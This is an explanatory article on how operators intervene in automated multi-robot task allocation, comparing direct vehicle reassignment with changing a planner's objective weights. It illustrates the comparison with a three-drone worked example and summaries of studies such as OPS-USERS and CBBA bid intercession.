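# Reassigning vehicles directly or changing the planner's objectives: how operators intervene in automated task allocation

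## How a planner allocates tasks and where an operator can intervene

Task allocation is the problem of deciding which vehicle in a group does which job. It arises when several drones, boats or ground robots share a mission, such as surveillance, parcel delivery, environmental monitoring or search and rescue. Researchers usually call it multi-robot task allocation. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) describes it as assigning mission tasks to a robot team subject to constraints from the robots, the tasks and the environment. The software that does this, the planner, produces a plan, which is a complete allocation of tasks to vehicles. If the operator supervising the vehicles wants a different plan, they can either change a vehicle's task by hand or change the planner's inputs and have it compute a new plan.

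### What the planner works from

A planner needs a list of vehicles, a list of tasks and an objective, which is a formula that scores plans. The objective typically multiplies quantities such as travel time and fuel by weights, which set how much each quantity counts relative to the others, and adds up the results. A planner also has constraints, which are conditions that every plan must meet regardless of its score. For example, *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) describes a problem in which a robot may take a task only if its capability matches what the task requires.

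Later work still borrows its formal statement of the problem from Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. Let $x_{ij}$ equal 1 if vehicle $i$ gets task $j$, and 0 otherwise. The planner then looks for the plan that maximises

$$\sum_i \sum_j c_{ij}(x_i, p_i)\, x_{ij}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the reward for having vehicle $i$ do task $j$, and $p_i$ is the order in which vehicle $i$ does its tasks. No vehicle may have more than a set number of tasks, and no task may have more than one vehicle. A planner that minimises cost solves the same kind of problem with the sign reversed.

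The choice of objective matters a good deal, even before anyone decides on weights. Lott and Honary compare two common objectives. Minimising the longest route any robot travels, a proxy for when the mission ends, tends to spread tasks across the team. Minimising the team's total travel can favour giving neighbouring tasks to a few robots while the others do little.

### Three drones and three sites

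Suppose three reconnaissance drones, A, B and C, have to visit three sites, X, Y and Z, one site each. Each pairing of drone and site has a travel time in minutes and an exposure score for how visible the drone is to hostile observers on the way. The figures in this example are invented.

| Drone | Site X | Site Y | Site Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 min, exposure 8 | 6 min, exposure 3 | 9 min, exposure 0 |
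| B | 12 min, exposure 4 | 4 min, exposure 1 | 6 min, exposure 2 |
| C | 9 min, exposure 0 | 8 min, exposure 2 | 5 min, exposure 10 |

The planner minimises total time plus $w$ times total exposure, with the weight $w$ set to 0.2. One point of exposure therefore counts as much as 12 seconds of flight. There are six possible plans:

| Plan | A | B | C | Total time | Total exposure | Score at w = 0.2 |
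|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z | 13 | 19 | 16.8 |
| 2 | X | Z | Y | 18 | 12 | 20.4 |
| 3 | Y | X | Z | 23 | 17 | 26.4 |
| 4 | Y | Z | X | 21 | 5 | 22.0 |
| 5 | Z | X | Y | 29 | 6 | 30.2 |
| 6 | Z | Y | X | 22 | 1 | 22.2 |

Plan 1 scores best, at 13 + 0.2 × 19 = 16.8. It is the fastest of the six plans and also the most exposed, as expected with such a low weight on exposure.

The operator wants A to go to Y instead because A's route to X passes a road that is missing from the planner's data, and the operator has reason to keep the drone away from it. Only plans 3 and 4 send A to Y, and the better of them scores 5.2 points worse than plan 1. Judged by these scores, the change looks like a mistake, but the scores don't account for the road.

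### The consensus-based bundle algorithm

A planner can score every plan when there are only six, but ten drones and ten sites allow 3,628,800. Exact methods still work at that size if each pairing has its own fixed cost, as in the example. They become impractical for large teams when each vehicle flies a route through several tasks, because the cost of a task then depends on what else is on the route. Buckman (2018) notes in *Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic, Time-Sensitive Tasks* that this version of the problem is NP-hard, like the travelling salesperson problem it contains. Practical planners therefore produce plans that are good by their own objective but often not the best.

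Planners also differ in where the computing happens. A centralised planner collects all the information at one node, while a decentralised planner runs on the vehicles, which exchange messages. The decentralised design removes the single point of failure, but vehicles with inconsistent information may do the same job twice.

The consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), which Choi and colleagues introduced in 2009, is decentralised and works like an auction without an auctioneer. Each vehicle stores a bundle (the tasks it has claimed, in the order it claimed them) and a path (the same tasks, in the order it will do them). It also stores the highest bid it has made or received for each task, which vehicle made that bid, and the time of its latest information from each of the other vehicles. The algorithm alternates between two phases.

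In the bundle-building phase, a vehicle tries each task it has not yet claimed at every position in its path. Its bid for a task is the largest increase in its own score that any of those positions gives. It sets aside the tasks on which another vehicle has already bid more, claims the task with the highest remaining bid, and repeats the process with the longer path. It stops when it reaches its task limit or has no task left that it could win.

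In the consensus phase, the vehicle exchanges its lists of bids and winners with its neighbours, the vehicles it has a direct link to. If two vehicles have claimed the same task, the higher bid wins. The losing vehicle releases that task and every task it claimed afterwards, because it calculated those later bids assuming the lost task was on its route. It then returns to the building phase.

To run this on the three drones, we can give every site a reward of 20 and set each bid to 20 minus the travel time minus 0.2 times the exposure. A's highest bid is 14.4, for X. B's is 15.8, for Y, and C's is 13.0, for Z. Each drone has claimed a different site, so the first exchange of messages confirms plan 1. *Extending Consensus-based Task Allocation Algorithms with Bid Intercession to Foster Mixed-Initiative* (Guillet, Grand and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three robots compete to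 deliver medical supplies to earthquake survivors. A ground robot bids 10, and two drones bid 8 and 6. Once the robots have shared their bids, the ground robot gets the task because its bid is highest, and the drones look for other work.

CBBA has probably remained in use partly because it comes with guarantees. In Buckman's summary, the vehicles reach a conflict-free plan within a number of message rounds that grows with the number of tasks times the width of the network. This is the plan a central planner would reach by repeatedly picking the best remaining vehicle-task pair. For certain objectives, its score is at least half the best possible. The proof requires diminishing returns, meaning that a task never becomes more valuable to a vehicle because the vehicle has taken on others. Real objectives do not always meet this condition. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion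 For Large Agile Constellations* (2026), which uses a CBBA variant to divide observations among satellites, has to warp its scores before bidding so that the vehicles still reach agreement.

### Replans

Plans rarely last long. In *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues list the usual vehicle-related reasons: drones suffer damage, run out of fuel and drop out. New tasks also arrive during a mission. A replan is any recomputation of the plan, whether triggered by an event, a timer or the operator.

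Replanning methods differ in how many existing assignments they reopen. When a new task appears, vehicles running CBBA can keep their bundles and only try to add the new task. This is quick, but Buckman shows that a vehicle already at its limit cannot bid, even if it is the only one that can do the new task well. Clearing all bundles and rerunning the whole auction allows better coordination, but it takes longer, and any vehicle's tasks may be reassigned. Buckman's own variant clears only the tasks with the lowest bids, so that the team can trade speed against coordination.

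Designers also choose when to announce new tasks to the robots. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems*, simulated four robots that knew of 8 tasks at the start and learned of 42 more during the run. They compared announcing each new task immediately with announcing tasks in batches. When a task arrived roughly every 13 seconds, batches of four made tasks that arrived during the run wait an average of 20 to 24 seconds longer for a robot. Batching did not always reduce computation; with a single-task algorithm related to CBBA, the same batches cut the processors' work by 29% when tasks came slowly but raised it by 23% when they came fast. In all of these runs, robots kept their current goals and remaining routes when new tasks were announced, so a new task did not by itself reopen the existing plan.

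Some systems let the operator review a new plan before it takes effect. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, by Clare, Cummings and colleagues, describes a 2012 experiment with OPS-USERS, a test bed in which CBBA allocates tasks to a mixed group of air and sea vehicles. When the software finds a plan at least 5% better than the current one, a button turns green and flashes, and the operator can accept, reject or modify the new plan. The vehicles can still swap tasks among themselves without waiting for the ground station, so a plan the operator has changed may change again within minutes.

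### Where an operator can act

Operators usually step in, as in the example, because they have information that the planner lacks. An allocation algorithm considers only factors that someone has modelled, as Guillet and colleagues stress, and modelling more of them requires more data and computing time. In their earthquake scenario, the operator has spotted a downed power line that the robots' sensors missed on the ground robot's route, and knows that the building is too unstable for a heavy machine. Ramchurn and colleagues describe a milder case, in which the operator would rather have a drone approach from the south than from the east because the ground below the southern route is worth filming.

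Evidence from outside the vehicle literature suggests that designers often can't model such things in advance. *Designing a Generic Human-Machine Framework for Real-time Supply Chain Planning*, by Gaudreault, Quimper and colleagues, covers production planning in industries such as forest products. It reports that decision-makers do not know all their own constraints and discover some of them only when they see a plan that violates them.

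An operator can change the finished plan through direct reassignment, which means changing a vehicle's task by hand while the software recomputes nothing else. Moving drone A from X to Y this way takes one command, but it leaves X without a drone, and B is already on its way to Y.

The operator can also change the constraints and have the planner recompute. A lock fixes one vehicle to one task and leaves the rest of the plan open. If A is locked to Y, the planner still chooses where B and C go. Ramchurn and colleagues built a planner for search drones that accepts such locks. Their motivating example is nearly the same, with three agents heading to three points and an operator who wants to move one and have the others rearrange themselves. A bound limits a total. For example, the operator might cap the whole group's exposure at 10 without naming any drone.

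The operator can instead retune the planner, which here means changing its objective by raising or lowering $w$ and letting it recompute the allocation. Designers normally fix the weights before the mission, but Clare and colleagues let operators adjust them while the vehicles were under way by marking quantities such as area coverage or target tracking as high priority. These operators could not assign a task directly to a single vehicle, so a request like "A to Y" had to go through the planner.

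Standard CBBA offers none of these controls while it runs. Guillet and colleagues note that an operator who wants to use extra knowledge has to take back full control of the robots. They propose letting the operator bid on a vehicle's behalf, with the operator's bid taking priority over the vehicle's own and replacing it. To keep the ground robot away from the power line, the operator raises one drone's bid from 6 to 11, which beats the ground robot's 10, and the auction continues as usual. Among the three reconnaissance drones, A bids 13.4 for Y and B bids 15.8, so any override above 15.8 would win A the site. This kind of override is somewhere between retuning and a lock. It formally changes a score, but only for one vehicle and one task, and a high enough bid has much the same effect as a lock.

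They tested the idea in 880 simulated runs with four robots and 50 tasks. Visiting a site could reveal a follow-up job that only one of two types of robot could do. The "operator" was a program that foresaw these jobs and bid for suitable robots, so the results measure the benefit of good information in the auction and are little evidence of how well people would bid. When the program intervened on every task, the total delay in completing follow-up jobs fell by at least two thirds in every scenario, but the robots exchanged more messages. Total delay over all tasks also fell, except in the most lopsided scenario, where nearly all the follow-up jobs were of one type. In that scenario, plain CBBA had 17.2% less delay on average, because the overrides had steered most of the work to a single robot while the others stood idle.

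## The case for changing the objective and letting the planner recompute

One argument for changing the planner's objectives is that they are closer to how operators think about a mission. According to Clare and colleagues' summary, Hanson and colleagues found that people working with an algorithm that scheduled several drones thought less about numerical optimisation than about overall goals and tactical objectives. If the planner has a weight for exposure, an operator who decides that the group is too visible can simply change that weight. Otherwise, the operator has to do the planner's job of working out which vehicles to move and where to send them.

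Changing the objective may also save the operator effort. The operator can set a new weight in one action, whether the group has four vehicles or four hundred, and it affects how the planner scores every vehicle's tasks. Reassigning vehicles by hand takes at least one command for each vehicle that has to change tasks.

### Command by goals

Cummings, How and colleagues at MIT designed the OPS-USERS test bed around this view. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, they argue that one operator can control several vehicles effectively only by giving the group high-level tasks. They say that commanding vehicles one at a time adds workload and takes operators' attention away from decisions that require experience and judgement.

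In OPS-USERS, the operator chooses which tasks go in the plan, and the software assigns them to vehicles. If the operator dislikes where the vehicles are searching, they can right-click on a neglected part of the map and create a search task there, with a priority and a time window. The vehicles then reallocate their tasks to fit it in. When the operator accepts a plan, the planner sends the vehicles only a prioritised list of tasks, and the vehicles divide the tasks among themselves (Clare, 2010, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*).

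The fixed objective in the early version of OPS-USERS annoyed some users. In surveys after one experiment, about 35% of participants expressed frustration with the planner. One wrote that it "doesn't have same priorities I do", and another described a clash between what they wanted the drones to do and what the algorithm decided. Clare took these complaints as a reason to let operators change the objective's weights, though the second could equally be a reason to let them assign vehicles directly.

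Researchers outside the OPS-USERS team also support this idea. Thomer (2007), in *Trust-Based Design of Human-Guided Algorithms*, argues that designers often struggle to model a changing problem or capture everything the decision-maker wants, so the person using the algorithm should be able to steer it towards solutions that match their own objectives. Clare reports that Marquez, who built a planning aid for routes on the Moon, similarly concluded that users should be able to change the cost function and watch how the solution responds. On this view, retuning also helps operators learn what the planner is trading off, because they can see how the plan responds to a weight.

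Setting weights is only one way to command by goals. Miller and colleagues' Playbook offers the operator a set of ready-made "plays" built from tasks that uncrewed vehicles commonly perform. Clare and colleagues suspect that this is too limiting for missions that change unexpectedly, since the operator can pick a play but can't tell the planner what they want from the play. The finding that operators don't think in terms of numerical optimisation also counts against weights, because weights are numbers.

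A current US military programme, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, is based on the same general idea. The Defense Innovation Unit and its partners opened it on 13 January 2026 as a prize challenge worth up to $100 million. DIU (2026) calls for software that can turn a commander's spoken, written or touch-based instructions into commands for many kinds of vehicle. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs one of the partner organisations, asked for plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in place of menus and programming. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the aim is for one service member without special training to give broad commands to a group of vehicles at once.

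Of the four items on Donovan's list, priorities are the closest to weights, while constraints are a different kind of intervention. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* cites a sample order from DIU to shadow a vessel at 20 kilometres and avoid radar exposure, which does not specify a vehicle to do the job. The distance looks like a constraint, but avoiding radar could become either a constraint or a weight, depending on how the software translates the sentence. The programme is therefore stronger evidence for command by goals in general than for retuning in particular.

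The programme has not yet produced public evidence that this works. The Department of War announced on 19 November 2026 that it had advanced the programme (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). A Navy official involved said the teams were building capabilities that cut operator workload, but the news report gives no measurements. The department will publish the results when the challenge ends.

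### What a change of weight does to the three drones

The example with drones A, B and C shows both the appeal of retuning and how oddly a plan can respond to it. With exposure weighted by $w$, plan 1, which sends A to X, B to Y and C to Z, scores $13 + 19w$. Plan 6, which sends A to Z, B to Y and C to X, scores $22 + w$. They tie when

$$13 + 19w = 22 + w, \quad \text{so} \quad w = 0.5.$$

Plan 6 takes nine minutes longer in total but has 18 fewer points of exposure, so it is the better plan once the operator will accept more than half a minute of extra time to avoid one point. None of the other four plans has the lowest score at any weight. They include plan 4, the better of the two that send A to Y.

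| Weight w | Score of plan 1 | Score of plan 4 | Score of plan 6 | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 16.80 | 22.00 | 22.20 | 1 |
| 0.49 | 22.31 | 23.45 | 22.49 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 22.69 | 23.55 | 22.51 | 6 |
| 2.00 | 51.00 | 31.00 | 24.00 | 6 |

Raising $w$ from 0.49 to 0.51 makes A and C swap sites, while B stays where it is. Raising it from 0.20 to 0.49, or from 0.51 to 2 or 100, changes nothing. The plan therefore changes when the weight crosses 0.5, and how far the operator moves the weight hardly matters.

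Supporters of retuning think this swap is what a planner should provide. The operator only has to decide that exposure matters more, without having to notice that A can reach Z unseen, that C can reach X unseen, or that both drones have to move for either to benefit. The swap cuts total exposure from 19 to 1. It also takes A off the route to X, which the operator may have wanted because of the road, although A ends up at Z instead of Y.

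Changing the objective saves more effort as the group grows. Suppose the operator supervises a hundred such trios, each with its own three sites and too far from the others to trade tasks. Raising $w$ from 0.4 to 0.6 then reassigns 200 drones. Doing this by hand would take 200 commands, and the operator would first have to find the hundred pairs worth swapping.

These figures assume a planner that compares complete plans. CBBA builds a plan from individual bids, so it may switch at a different weight. With a reward of 20 for each site, as before, B wins Y at $w = 0.6$. A then wins X with a bid of 11.2 against C's 11.0, and C gets Z. The drones stay with plan 1 at a score of 24.4, even though plan 6 would score 22.6. The swap happens only when $w$ rises above 0.625 and C outbids A for X. An operator who raised $w$ from 0.4 to 0.6 would see no change and might wrongly conclude that plan 1 was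 still the best at the new weight.

Sudden jumps can also mislead people. *Human-automated path planning optimization and decision support* reports an experiment in which people planned routes under time pressure with the help of automation. They could end up with poor solutions when small changes in the input produced very conspicuous changes in the path. They chose paths by criteria such as metabolic cost and the position of the sun, so the result applies to task allocation only by analogy. Participants also optimised complex cost functions better than a simple one based on time, which is more encouraging for retuning.

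### Human guidance with a fixed objective

Before anyone could change the weights in OPS-USERS, Cummings and colleagues measured how much human guidance improved on the planner's decisions. Participants supervised a fixed-wing drone, a rotary-wing drone, a surface vessel and an armed drone. The vehicles had to search for moving targets, track the ones they found and destroy the hostile ones.

Participants could influence the plan by creating search tasks or making what-if requests. To make a what-if request, they dragged an unassigned task into an area of the screen, and the planner looked for a plan that included it. A display then compared this plan with the current one and with the planner's own proposal. If the task didn't fit because of time, fuel or higher-priority work, it popped back out of the area.

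The baseline was 27 runs by a single "perfectly obedient" operator, who accepted every proposed plan and never added a search task unprompted. With human guidance, the vehicles covered up to 30% more area and found up to 50% more targets, but they tracked targets no better and destroyed no more hostile ones.

The planner's short horizon probably explains part of the gain. A vehicle with time to spare chose its search path only four waypoints ahead, because the computation grows exponentially with the path's length. People could see that a distant part of the map had gone unsearched and send a vehicle there. They were also better at judging when to revisit an area. They could add little to the planner's tracking, which depends on rapidly calculating where targets and vehicles will be.

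The size of the gain is less certain than these figures suggest, because the comparison includes only the nine of 31 participants who consistently reviewed the planner's proposals when the software prompted them. Cummings and colleagues chose these nine partly because they had performed better than the other 22. The nine did change about a third of the proposed plans, so they were not passive, but a typical operator may have added much less. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about weights. Its participants succeeded by telling the planner where to search, which is more specific than telling it how much searching matters.

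### Control of weights before a mission

Forest, Kahn and colleagues let people change weights in an experiment on planning missions for several drones. They presented *The Design and Evaluation of Human-Guided Algorithms for Mission Planning* at a 2007 conference of the American Society of Naval Engineers. Six people planned missions against targets whose values and risks they knew in advance. Clare describes interfaces with sliders for five weights, covering the total value of the targets, risk, the share of available missiles used, distance and mission time. The instructions encouraged participants to maximise target value and minimise time.

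An interface that gave no control over the weights produced the best plans, judged by value and time. But participants gave their highest rating to the interface with the most control. They found the sliders intuitive and trusted the resulting plans more.

Forest and colleagues suspected that participants had considered more than value and time when choosing plans, and conversations afterwards confirmed that they had, for example by setting their own tolerance for risk. Whether their plans were worse therefore depends on whose objective should count. If the extra caution was sensible, a score based only on value and time penalises it unfairly, just as the three-drone planner's scores penalise keeping A away from the road. But these participants had been told what to optimise, and some apparently optimised something else. An operator who changes a weight that affects every vehicle also applies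 their personal preference for caution to all of them.

Six people are too few to settle the question. They also had far more time than an operator would have during a mission, since each search by the algorithm took 20 to 30 seconds and planning could take up to 15 minutes.

### Control of weights during a mission

Clare and colleagues tested retuning under time pressure. They recruited 30 students and researchers, only one of whom had military experience, and gave them the same mix of four vehicles to supervise. Each participant completed two simulated missions of 20 minutes, with ten moving targets hidden at the start. In the standard mission, the orders were to track every target found and destroy every hostile one. In the other mission, the rules of engagement, which set the priorities and determined when destroying targets was allowed, changed every five minutes:

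| From minute | Top priority | Lower priorities | Destroying hostile targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cover as much area as possible | Track known targets | Forbidden |
| 5 | Search the south-east and south-west | Track known targets | Forbidden |
| 10 | Track all targets closely | Save fuel, then destroy hostile targets | Allowed |
| 15 | Destroy all hostile targets | None given | Ordered |

Three groups of ten participants each used a different interface. One group had a fixed objective that rewarded assigning many tasks, especially high-priority ones, and short switching times. The other two groups could choose among five goals: covering area, carrying out the operator's own search and loiter tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. The one-goal interface let operators select one goal at a time, while the several-goals interface let them select any combination.

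A goal had a weight of 1.0 if the operator selected it and 0.05 otherwise, except that destroying hostile targets had a weight of 0 unless selected, so that the planner wouldn't plan attacks without permission. Clare and colleagues offered no values in between because people who adjust a number often stay too close to where it started.

These settings could change the vehicles' behaviour drastically. When an operator selected area coverage, for example, the vehicles ignored the operator's own search tasks and stopped actively tracking known targets. Operators could not enter the minute 10 orders in full with either interface, because the orders ranked three goals. With the one-goal interface, they could cover only tracking. With the several-goals interface, they could select all three, but the planner then gave them equal weight.

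Clare and colleagues found that the choice of interface made no significant difference to overall mission performance, which they measured by area covered, targets found, time spent tracking and hostile targets destroyed. This result is weak evidence against retuning because, with ten people in each group, the study could detect only fairly large differences. All three groups could also still steer the planner using search tasks and what-if requests.

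The one-goal interface had one advantage, on a narrower measure. Operators using it found more targets than either of the other groups during the first five minutes of the mission with changing orders, when finding new targets was the top priority. A single high weight seems to work well when the orders contain a single goal.

Letting operators change the weights also seems to have improved their situation awareness, or their understanding of what was going on. Clare and colleagues measured this by sending operators questions by chat and by checking whether they correctly reclassified unknown targets after receiving intelligence about them. Operators with the several-goals interface answered the questions more accurately than either of the other groups, although one of the two differences narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Both groups that could change the weights were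 better at reclassifying targets than the group that couldn't.

Clare and colleagues think choosing goals kept people more involved in the mission. That's plausible, but operators also reclassified targets more accurately in the mission with changing orders, whichever interface they had. Frequent reminders of what the mission is for may have a similar effect.

The additional control did not measurably increase operators' workload. The groups were busy for similar shares of the time, rated themselves about equally busy and spent similar amounts of time on the planning display. At two points in the mission with changing orders, operators with the several-goals interface answered chat messages faster than those with the fixed objective, so they may have had some attention to spare.

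However, changing the objective takes a single action only if the available settings match what the operator wants. Operators changed it an average of 28.3 times in 20 minutes with the one-goal interface, compared with 12.4 times with the several-goals interface. With the one-goal interface, operators who wanted to balance two goals had to keep switching between them until the planner produced an acceptable plan.

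In the mission with changing orders, three operators broke the rules of engagement by destroying a hostile target during the first ten minutes. All three had the one-goal interface. If the interface made no difference, they would all be in that group by chance about 3% of the time. The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on three people. Clare and colleagues think constantly switching goals probably made mistakes more likely, but say inexperience, insufficient training or poor design may also have contributed. A constraint that forbade attacks would have prevented this error whatever goal the operator had selected.

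Operators with the several-goals interface rated their own performance and confidence higher than the other groups did, but they were not significantly more satisfied with the plans. One of them complained that the planner made some obviously poor decisions and wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Being able to change the objective evidently didn't always make it easy to get a particular result.

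The two adjustable interfaces also differed from the fixed one in their objective, whose five goals closely matched the measures Clare and colleagues used to judge performance. Any benefit might therefore come from better goals rather than from the operator's ability to adjust them during the mission. Clare and colleagues leave open whether a well-chosen fixed objective would have done as well.

More importantly, the results only compare a planner with adjustable weights to one without them. No group could assign a task to a particular vehicle, so the results can't show whether an operator who wants vehicle A to go to Y would do better by changing a weight or by sending A there.

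### Effort and the size of the group

Neither OPS-USERS experiment varied the number of vehicles, so neither tested the claim that the operator's effort need not grow with that number. In *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Macbeth and Cummings (2012) flew several real vehicles outdoors with a collaborative scheduling system. The flights were a valuable check on how such systems cope with vehicle failures and an uncertain environment, which is a different problem from scale.

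The arithmetic behind the claim is correct but incomplete. The operator may have to change the weights several times, as users of the one-goal interface did, and may also want to check what the new plan does with each vehicle before accepting it. That check can take more work when the group is larger. OPS-USERS reduces the work by showing totals, such as the area a plan would search and the share of high-priority tasks it would assign, but those totals would not show that a particular drone was about to fly past a road.

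The closest test of the effort claim is Bruni and Cummings's study of Tomahawk cruise missile planning, which Clare describes. Participants paired missiles from different launchers with preplanned missions. In one interface, they chose and ranked criteria to set a search algorithm's weights, and could then adjust its solution by hand. This interface required significantly fewer information-processing steps than a more manual method and produced plans of statistically similar quality. Participants didn't have to decide within seconds, and their missions didn't change as they planned. Because they could also correct the algorithm's solution by hand, the study supports combining the two kinds of intervention more than relying on weights alone.

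## The case for reassigning vehicles directly

An operator who wants drone A at site Y can send it there directly. One argument for allowing this is that operators know things about a mission that the planner's objective leaves out, and they can't always add them to the planner's inputs before the vehicles act on the plan. Another is that an operator who sends a vehicle somewhere by hand knows where it will go, whereas changing a weight in the objective may move that vehicle, other vehicles or none. A third is that an operator can later explain a specific order and the reasons for it.

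All of this is plausible, but operators also intervene when they have no information that the planner lacks. Reassigning a vehicle directly also makes the result certain only for that vehicle.

### Knowledge that the planner lacks

The road on A's route and the downed power line in Guillet and colleagues' earthquake scenario are invented examples. They show that an operator could have useful knowledge, but not how often operators do. The best evidence on how often comes from retail, where companies can measure what happens when staff override an algorithm.

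George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a field experiment that Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran at a US car parts retailer. The retailer's software recommended removing products that were performing badly to free up shelf space. The company's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. For 12 months, across more than 30,000 products, some stores followed the buyers' decisions while a random selection of other stores followed the software.

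The stores that followed the buyers were 5.77% less profitable. For products new to the market, however, the buyers' overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. The losses came from products with mature or declining sales, which made up most of the range. Kesavan and Kushwaha think the buyers did better on new products because they had information the software lacked. The software had no sales history for a new part, but buyers could ask suppliers, who already sold that part to car dealerships for warranty repairs. Interviews confirmed that buyers and suppliers had these conversations all the time, although the experiment did not test whether the conversations caused the gain.

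*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, similarly reports that managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding the model when historical data were limited or conditions were uncertain. They could also do harm when stakeholders pressured them or their incentives conflicted with good forecasting. *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment* (2010) also gives incentives as a reason why supermarket managers might ignore automated orders. Some overrides look more like habit. According to *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers constantly postponed orders the software recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing.

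Overrides therefore seem to help when people have relevant information that the software lacks, and to do harm when people act on habit, pressure or a different goal. An operator who keeps A away from an unmapped road is like a buyer who has heard from a supplier about a new part. An operator who moves A because its route looks inefficient is more like a buyer overruling the software on an established product, since the planner has already compared the routes. The analogy is loose, because a retailer can compare profits over a year, while an operator may never learn how the original plan would have turned out. Still, it suggests that operators could check, before intervening, whether they can name a fact missing from the planner's data.

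### Adding the knowledge in time

If the operator can state the fact, they could also give it to the planner. This would often be better, because the planner could then keep other drones away from the road too, including in later plans. The case for a direct order depends on the planner being too slow or awkward to update.

It can certainly be awkward. Suppose the operator tries to describe the road by raising the exposure score of A's route to X, which is currently 8. No route in the example scores above 10, so 20 might seem like a strong warning. But at $w = 0.2$ this only raises the score of plan 1 from 16.8 to 19.2, and it remains the best plan. If $E$ is the new exposure score for that route, the planner switches to plan 4 only when

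$$13 + 0.2(11 + E) > 22, \quad \text{so} \quad E > 34.$$

An operator who entered 35 would get the best plan that sends A to Y, but few people would guess that number under time pressure. If the interface allows it, the operator could avoid guessing by forbidding A from going to X.

The purpose of a mission can also be hard to put into numbers. Gupta (2019), in *Human Performance in Solving Multi-UAV Over-Constrained Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problems*, had 16 students and staff at Delft University of Technology re-route 4 to 14 delivery drones by hand. The drones had depleted batteries and new customers appeared, so no plan could satisfy all the limits on battery, payload and simultaneous arrivals at the depot. Participants chose which limits to break. They faced each scenario twice, once delivering food, water and medicine to avalanche victims and once delivering coffee beans, with the map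 rotated so that they wouldn't recognise it.

Participants reached more people when delivering to avalanche victims than when delivering coffee, but they also let more drones exceed their battery limits and got fewer home. Some sent drones on a last delivery knowing the drones could not return. Gupta concludes that a human should stay in the control loop, because routing algorithms don't use the mission to decide which constraint to relax. But a designer who foresaw both missions could have given the planner a different penalty for losing a drone in each. The experiment does show that people can act within minutes on a purpose that nobody has quantified.

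### What the swap does to the three drones

In plan 3, the operator sends A to Y by hand and sends B to X to keep it covered. C continues to Z.

| Drone | Before the swap | After the swap | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X: 4 min, exposure 8 | Y: 6 min, exposure 3 | +1.0 |
| B | Y: 4 min, exposure 1 | X: 12 min, exposure 4 | +8.6 |
| C | Z: 5 min, exposure 10 | Z: 5 min, exposure 10 | 0 |
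| Whole group | 13 min, exposure 19 | 23 min, exposure 17 | +9.6 |

A is now where the operator wanted it. The score rose from 16.8 to 26.4, almost entirely because B's trip is now three times as long. The operator was thinking about A and did not consider B's trip, and the planner did not recompute anything. The group now needs 12 minutes to reach all three sites, up from 5.

The scores still leave out the road, so plan 3 is better than plan 1 if the operator would accept 9.6 more minutes of total flight to keep A away from it. But plan 4 also sends A to Y and scores 22.0. To find it by hand, the operator would have to notice that C should take over X and B should go to Z, which means changing all three drones' assignments to move one drone. They would also need to check that the drone they send to X doesn't fly past the same road.

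Even A's new assignment is certain only until the next replan. If the planner has no record of the operator's order, it may send A back to X.

### The task that the vehicle leaves behind

Before the operator sends A to Y, an interface should at least warn that this will leave X without a drone and Y with two. It can then ask the operator to choose another drone for X, offer to swap the two drones, or return X to the planner.

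Klein Koerkamp built the interface that Gupta later adapted, and describes it in *Human Control Performance in Solving Multi-UAV Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problems* (2017). To move a delivery from one drone to another, the operator unassigns it from the first and then assigns it to the other. Unassigned customers stay visible on the map, and when the operator selects a drone, ellipses show which customers it could still reach in its remaining flight time. The two steps prevent operators from sending two drones to the same customer, but they add clicks, and Klein Koerkamp recommends letting operators exchange deliveries directly.

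Railway schedulers can reassign vehicles without leaving a gap. Zajic, Hechtl and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Exploration of Iterative Schedule Modifications*, describe a system for assigning locomotives and other powered units to trains. When two units of the same type are at a station at the same time, a scheduler can swap all their later assignments, so every train still has a unit. Before accepting a swap, the scheduler sees how much delay each unit would gain or lose, and the net effect. Afterwards, the software simulates the whole revised schedule with random delays based on six months of real operations.

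For the three drones, a display like this would show +1.0 for A and +8.6 for B before the operator confirmed the swap. Seeing those figures might prompt the operator to look for another way to cover X.

Taking a vehicle off a task is more complicated when several vehicles share it. In *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel and Pinciroli, 2019), small robots work in teams to carry objects. If someone moves one robot by hand, its teammates pause until it reaches its new position. This protects the shared task, but it means an order to one robot can stop several others.

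### How well people edit plans by hand

Klein Koerkamp tested 16 graduate students with fleets of 4 to 14 drones and 12 to 84 customers. One or two drones failed five seconds into each six-minute scenario, and the students had to divide the stranded deliveries among the remaining drones, which had just enough capacity. Most students extended the neighboring routes to take in some of the stranded customers, then adjusted the routes beside those, and so on around the map.

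On average, the students' routes were less than 2% longer than those from an optimisation program. In two of the eight settings, the program found no valid plan with a 30-hour limit, but the students did not always find one either. The 2% figure probably understates the program's advantage, because the students could lengthen a drone's route to delay its arrival at a crowded depot. The program could not, so it sometimes produced a less efficient plan. Klein Koerkamp also tried only one optimisation method, and others may be faster or more reliable.

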